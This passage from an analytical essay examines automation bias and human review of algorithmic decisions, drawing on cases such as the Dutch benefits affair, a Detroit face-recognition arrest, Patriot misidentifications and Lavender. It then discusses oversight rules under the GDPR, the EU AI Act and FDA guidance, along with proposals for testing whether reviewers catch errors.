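| Staff marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 | 186 |
| Parents won their objection or request for revision | 46 of 67 | 51 of 81 |

The law required a reminder before the department stopped an allowance, but in both groups most parents who hadn't replied fully never got one. The agency found no sign that staff treated families more harshly because the model had selected them. Two outside professors checked the study's design and results, but the agency was investigating itself, and it recorded only which steps staff took, not whether their decisions were right. Most parents in either group who challenged a decision won, which suggests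 that many decisions were wrong, but few parents challenged one.

Over-reliance is therefore a poor explanation for most of the harm. Reviewers could not defer to a score they never saw, although they may have guessed that a selected file was suspicious. Hiding the score was a sensible precaution against automation bias, but it did not help a family that had lost a receipt. Picking applications at random would have spread the checks more fairly, but the "all or nothing" approach would still have ruined families. Reclaiming only the disputed amount would have made the debts much smaller, even if the department had kept the model and its discriminatory selection.

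Many families also got into trouble because the department stopped the allowances of all of a childcare organisation's customers at once when investigators suspected the organisation of fraud. Officials assumed that 80 percent of these parents were in the wrong, but the parliamentary committee found no figures to support this. In one case, known as CAF 11, officials carried on although investigators had found no evidence of fraud at the organisation.

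Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, gives the algorithm a more central role and estimates that the policy wrongly treated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds. The agency's figures suggest a smaller role. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 were officially recognised victims of the affair, and some of them may have suffered for reasons unrelated to the selection. However, the department also passed risk scores to fraud investigation teams, contrary to what the government first told parliament, so counting selected applications may miss some of the model's influence.

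Accounts of the affair differ partly because each inquiry had a limited scope. Parliament asked the 2020 committee to examine what ministers knew and why the harsh approach lasted so long, but excluded risk profiles that used nationality from its remit. A second committee's report, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), did examine those profiles. It blamed ministers, parliament, the agencies and the courts, and warned that the underlying problems persisted. Regulators are still following this up. In December 2025, the tax authority submitted a plan for testing its selection tools, and the data protection authority assessed that plan in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

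### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Staff in the Dutch affair never saw the model's score, but detectives who use face recognition do see its output. It is usually a list of photographs ranked by how closely they resemble a face in an image from the crime scene.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. State police had searched a database with a blurry still from the shop's security video, and the results included an old driving licence photo of Williams. The search report carried a warning that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. A detective then put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked out Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

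The line-up added little independent evidence because the software had already searched for someone who resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing line-up photos with the same video was likely to choose that face. Treating the line-up as separate confirmation is much like a doctor treating software's reading of the same X-ray as a second opinion. Large databases make the problem worse. If a search wrongly matched one person in a million, a database of ten million people would produce about ten innocent matches, even if the thief was not in it.

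The detective relied too much on the face-recognition match. A rule against arrests based on a match alone would not have been enough, because the line-up appeared to supply the additional evidence. Evidence such as phone location data would have provided an independent check on the match. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit therefore agreed not to make arrests based only on a face-recognition result followed by a line-up.

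Other people have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match, as Williams was. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The newspaper counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States. Nobody knows how many searches led to a correct arrest or how many wrongly accused people pleaded guilty, so an error rate can't be calculated from this count.

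### Patriot missiles and allied aircraft

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the system of an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border classified an approaching British Tornado jet as a missile designed to destroy radars. The crew had about a minute to decide what to do. They fired and killed both men on board. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

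The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several safeguards failed when a US Patriot battery mistook a British jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down in 2003. The Patriot system's criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's crew checked for a signal that identifies friendly aircraft but received none, possibly because of a fault on the Tornado. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic.

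The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Accepting the initial classification of the aircraft as a missile was over-reliance, but waiting would have been a serious risk if the missile had been real.

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also criticised the largely automatic way in which crews operated Patriot. According to the report, allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights and there were about 60 Patriot units, which created millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Even a tiny error rate could cause several deaths.

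Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Army's Patriot air defence system with the Navy's Aegis and argue that the Navy gave its crews more responsibility for judging the system's output.

### Lavender in Gaza

Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published in +972 Magazine, describes an Israeli system of that name and relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. There is no publicly available investigation of Lavender comparable to that of an accident board, which can examine equipment and question the crew.

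According to these officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A check of several hundred names had found it about 90 percent accurate. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said that commanders had approved the use of the lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence.

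The Israeli army rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian and denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met international law and the army's own rules. The army also said that it assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike, did not strike when the expected harm was excessive, and had no policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

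The two accounts disagree about what the system did and how carefully people checked it, and the public evidence can't settle either point. If the officers are right, automation bias is only part of the explanation. An analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name because a commander considers that sufficient is following a policy. The people who approved the system would also have decided to accept an error rate of 10 percent and decided how many civilian deaths to risk. If the army is right, analysts had a duty to check each target, and an investigation would need their records to determine whether they had the time and information to do so.

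### The moral crumple zone

After failures like these, the person who made the last decision is the easiest to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

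Elish's main historical example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter, and the designers had built a control room that gave the operators misleading information.

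Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes. The argument is about how much of the responsibility is theirs, which depends on what they could see and change. By this standard, blaming only the Patriot crew would create a moral crumple zone, since they had a minute to decide, a wrong classification and poor communications. The British investigators avoided this by also examining the software, training and equipment. The detective in Detroit had much more control, with plenty of time and a written warning, so holding him partly responsible seems fair.

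The Dutch affair fits Elish's idea less well. The reviewers had little control over the model or the repayment rule, but the inquiries did not single them out, and the cabinet resigned. For years, parents took the blame. The second parliamentary committee found that the law had made them responsible for managing the risks of a complicated system, and officials then treated their mistakes as fraud. Parents had even less control than the reviewers, because they could not see why the department had selected them and most could not get a fair hearing when they objected.

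## Laws that depend on human review

Lawmakers often try to prevent failures like these by requiring a person to make or review the decision. They have three main reasons. An official, unlike a score, can explain a decision and take responsibility for it. A reviewer may correct the system's errors or notice a fact it lacks. And people whose income or freedom is at stake deserve to have someone consider their particular circumstances.

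These aims are in tension with a common reason for buying the software. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) points out that governments adopt algorithms to make decisions more consistent, then call for human discretion so that officials can make exceptions. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", though none of the seven defines the word precisely.

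### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception is when someone has explicitly consented, but that person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

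The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could have an employee click "approve" on every decision. European data protection regulators tried to close it in 2018 with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who couldn't get a loan asked how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe her a full explanation, because the agency hadn't formally made the decision and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

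The ruling shifts attention from whether a person took part to how much the score influenced the result, which is hard to measure. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched most of the recommendations even when the judge had not seen them, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove strong influence. The influence was clearer in the SCHUFA case because, according to the German court, a poor score almost always led the bank to refuse a loan.

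California's 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone applies a similar idea to the workplace. Any such rule raises the question of how much the human has to do. If software lists 40 workers to dismiss and a manager signs every letter without opening a file, the manager has taken part but hardly decided anything.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both the design and the use of AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026), developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains that Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight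 to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

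Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. The students in Skitka's flight simulator knew the aid could be wrong, and the doctors in Pakistan had training in AI, but both groups still followed bad advice. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into more practical questions for hiring software, such as whether the system shows alternatives instead of a single answer, whether recruiters can correct a CV the software has misread, and whether more than one person oversees each case. Article 14 doesn't require any of these measures for hiring.

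The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. The second check helps less if both people rely on the same evidence. Suppose each checker would accept 40 percent of wrong matches. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 16 percent. If both compare the same blurry image with the same photograph, the same resemblance may fool them both, and the figure could stay close to 40 percent. The rule does not apply in policing and border control if EU or national law considers the second check disproportionate, even though a wrong match in those settings can lead to someone being detained.

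### The FDA's test for clinical software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to review advice can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software that gives it. Under federal law, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, so mammography software remains a device. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and test results, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

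For this last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what data the software uses and how they built and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected patient data. Software for critical, urgent decisions does not qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its output independently. The FDA says automation bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information. A program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease may be exempt, while one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is not.

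The guidance, dated 29 January 2026, is not legally binding and is somewhat more permissive than the 2022 version. The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the wording under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition, though urgency still counts under the fourth. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt. A single recommendation is convenient for a busy doctor but leaves them nothing to compare it with.

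The FDA's approach fits the evidence better than a general call for awareness because it considers how much time clinicians have and specifies what they should see. However, the legal test is whether the developer intends the software to let clinicians review its advice independently, and clinicians may not do so. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test usability. If a product is exempt and its users rarely check its advice, it may have had no independent review at all.

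### Green's objection

Green argues that most rules relying on human review require people to do things they usually can't, and make flawed systems look safe enough to use.

Much of Green's evidence for the first flaw comes from the kinds of experiments and court records described earlier. Green also cites a study of live facial recognition in London, in which police judged matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. A central example of the second flaw is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because a score is useful in sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

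Human review can also protect the people who chose the system from blame. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm for its precision, but called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected. After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had said that the face-recognition system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

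The first part of Green's argument is too general. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm, as Green would expect. But hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty scores, an exception Green mentions. There were others in later trials. Social workers in Colorado appeared to make better decisions with a score, and the judge in Dane County did better than the recommendations on violent crime, at least if both kinds of error count equally. Some people can therefore review advice well, particularly when they have relevant information that the system lacks.

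The second part holds even when reviewers are good at their job. In the Dutch benefits affair, even a perfect reviewer of individual files could not have changed the repayment rule or seen the overall pattern in whom the model selected.

### The moral objection to deference

Someone might reply to Green that human review shows respect for the person affected even if it doesn't reduce errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) argues that review shows this respect only if the reviewer actually exercises judgement.

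They distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, someone follows the system without looking at available evidence against it, which is a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the person has seen the evidence and follows the system anyway. For example, software classifies a lump in a patient's lung as harmless. The radiologist notices that the lump has irregular edges and that the patient is a heavy smoker, and she knows both are warning signs. She still sends the patient home because she trusts the software's classification more than her own judgment.

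Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the radiologist is not fully acting as an autonomous person, because she acts against her own conclusion. She also fails in a duty to the patient. The hospital keeps a human in the process to weigh the reasons that apply to this patient, and the software's general accuracy is not one of them. They consider such an error morally worse than the same error by a system openly permitted to decide alone, since the human was there to prevent it.

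Deferring to the software may still be better for the patient. Suppose the software is right in 70 of every 100 cases where it and the radiologist disagree. If she always follows her own judgement in those cases, she will make 70 errors instead of the 30 she would make by deferring. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably outperforms people on something they can't check. But they give the example of a loan officer who knows that a model was trained on too few applicants with irregular incomes. If he follows its advice on such an applicant because it is usually accurate, he is ignoring a specific reason to doubt it.

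That answer works for the loan officer but not for a reviewer who has only a hunch. The duty is more convincing if it requires reviewers to consider the evidence and be able to justify their decisions. A radiologist can meet this duty and still follow the software if she has good reason to think the software is more reliable than she is on lumps like this one.

There is some evidence that people defer to AI against their own judgement. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants used a partner's record to judge whether the partner would cooperate in a game. Among participants who thought this very unlikely, 6 percent chose to cooperate without advice, and 44 percent did so when they were given advice to cooperate, labelled as coming from AI. The same advice from a human expert made no significant difference.

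### Time, information, authority and feedback

To review advice well, a person needs enough time, information that doesn't come from the system, the authority to disagree, and some way to learn from mistakes. The table shows how far the main rules cover these needs.

| | GDPR, Article 22, with guidance | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Urgent decisions do not qualify for the exemption |
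| Independent information | Reviewer should weigh all relevant information | Reviewer must be able to interpret the output and know the system's limits | Clinician should see the basis of the advice and any gaps in the data |
| Authority | Reviewer must be able to change the decision | Reviewer must be able to override, and needs sufficient authority | Clinician makes the decision |
| Feedback on past decisions | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

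Time is the easiest condition to measure, yet neither European law sets a minimum. An agency with four reviewers and 400 files a day could meet every formal requirement and still allow only about four minutes per file. Spatola (2026) warns in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that agencies often introduce AI to save time, which makes review time an obvious thing to cut.

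The rules on information mostly cover the system, including how it works and when it fails. That knowledge is useful, but explanations often make people accept wrong advice as well as right advice. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had their own sources of information about the family, which gave them a better way to check the system's advice. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary of a file has no comparable check.

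All three sets of rules leave the reviewer free to disagree, but employers and regulators can make disagreement risky. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of risk scores but preferred to use them because it lowered their own professional risk. They also report that American doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, may get a reputation as "overprescribers" or even lose their licence. These people may not trust the system at all, so training them about automation bias would not help.

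The largest gap in these rules is that none requires an organisation to tell reviewers which of their past decisions were right. In bail or hiring it often can't, because it sees outcomes only for the people who were released or hired (the selective labels problem). Where the outcome becomes known, as in screening or fraud checks, sending it to the reviewer would take little effort.

Employers can also protect the reviewers' attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is about AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, but much of its advice also applies to decision support. It recommends pausing deliberately at important points, rotating staff, training people to recognise fatigue, and preserving professional skills. Its claim that oversight "degrades the overseer" goes beyond the evidence, since few studies have measured a loss of skill directly.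 Rotation and regular practice are still sensible precautions where a service can afford the staff.

### Proof that review works

Regulators could also ask for evidence that reviewers catch errors. The simplest measure is how often reviewers override the system, and some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. But the override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a system is right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and two reviewers each override it 50 times. One reverses exactly the 50 wrong answers and gets every case right. The other picks 50 cases at random and ends up with about 905 right, fewer than the system alone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining override rates with a close review of individual cases, the reasons for overrides and the time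 staff spent.

A more direct test is to give reviewers cases with known answers, including some with wrong advice, and count both the errors they catch and the correct advice they reject. The test needs to be fairly large, because if a reviewer catches 10 of 20 errors, their true rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent. An agency can get a more precise figure by pooling the results of all its reviewers, though that won't show which of them need help. It should also repeat the test, because Spatola reports experiments in which people who had got used to direct answers from an AI system became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

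*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways to check compliance with Article 14, ranging from simple checklists to expensive studies of whether oversight works. Studies are needed to show whether people press an override button at the right times, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

Green would make such evidence a condition of using an algorithm in important government decisions. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, humans should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the decision could be mostly automated. In cases between these, humans should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. Developers would test whether it helps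 in experiments, first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would use the system, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards.

Laboratory results often don't carry over to daily work, so a successful experiment should lead to a limited trial before full use. The Colorado trial shows that a public agency can randomise access to a score while continuing its normal work. Such a trial takes time and money, and a small town may not have enough cases to run one. It could rely on results from similar places, but the contrast between the bail studies suggests some caution.

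### Review by institutions

Even good evidence about reviewers doesn't settle whether an agency should use a system. Green therefore wants the public or an elected body to approve each system before an agency can use it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, does something similar for surveillance technology. City departments must publish a report on the planned use and its effects, and the city council discusses it in public before voting. This makes the people who choose a system accountable for that choice, instead of leaving the blame to the person who reviewed a case.

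Institutions can also see patterns that don't show up in any single file. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who review only overall results notice harm to individuals late. It recommends matching the type of review to the stakes, with a person approving each decision when large sums or vulnerable people are involved.

Appeals can catch some of the remaining errors, but they put the burden on people who have already suffered a wrong decision. A small number of appeals does not prove that a system works well, because people may not know they can object or may fear the consequences. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* suggests also checking how long appeals take, how often they succeed, and whether a different person re-examines the case.
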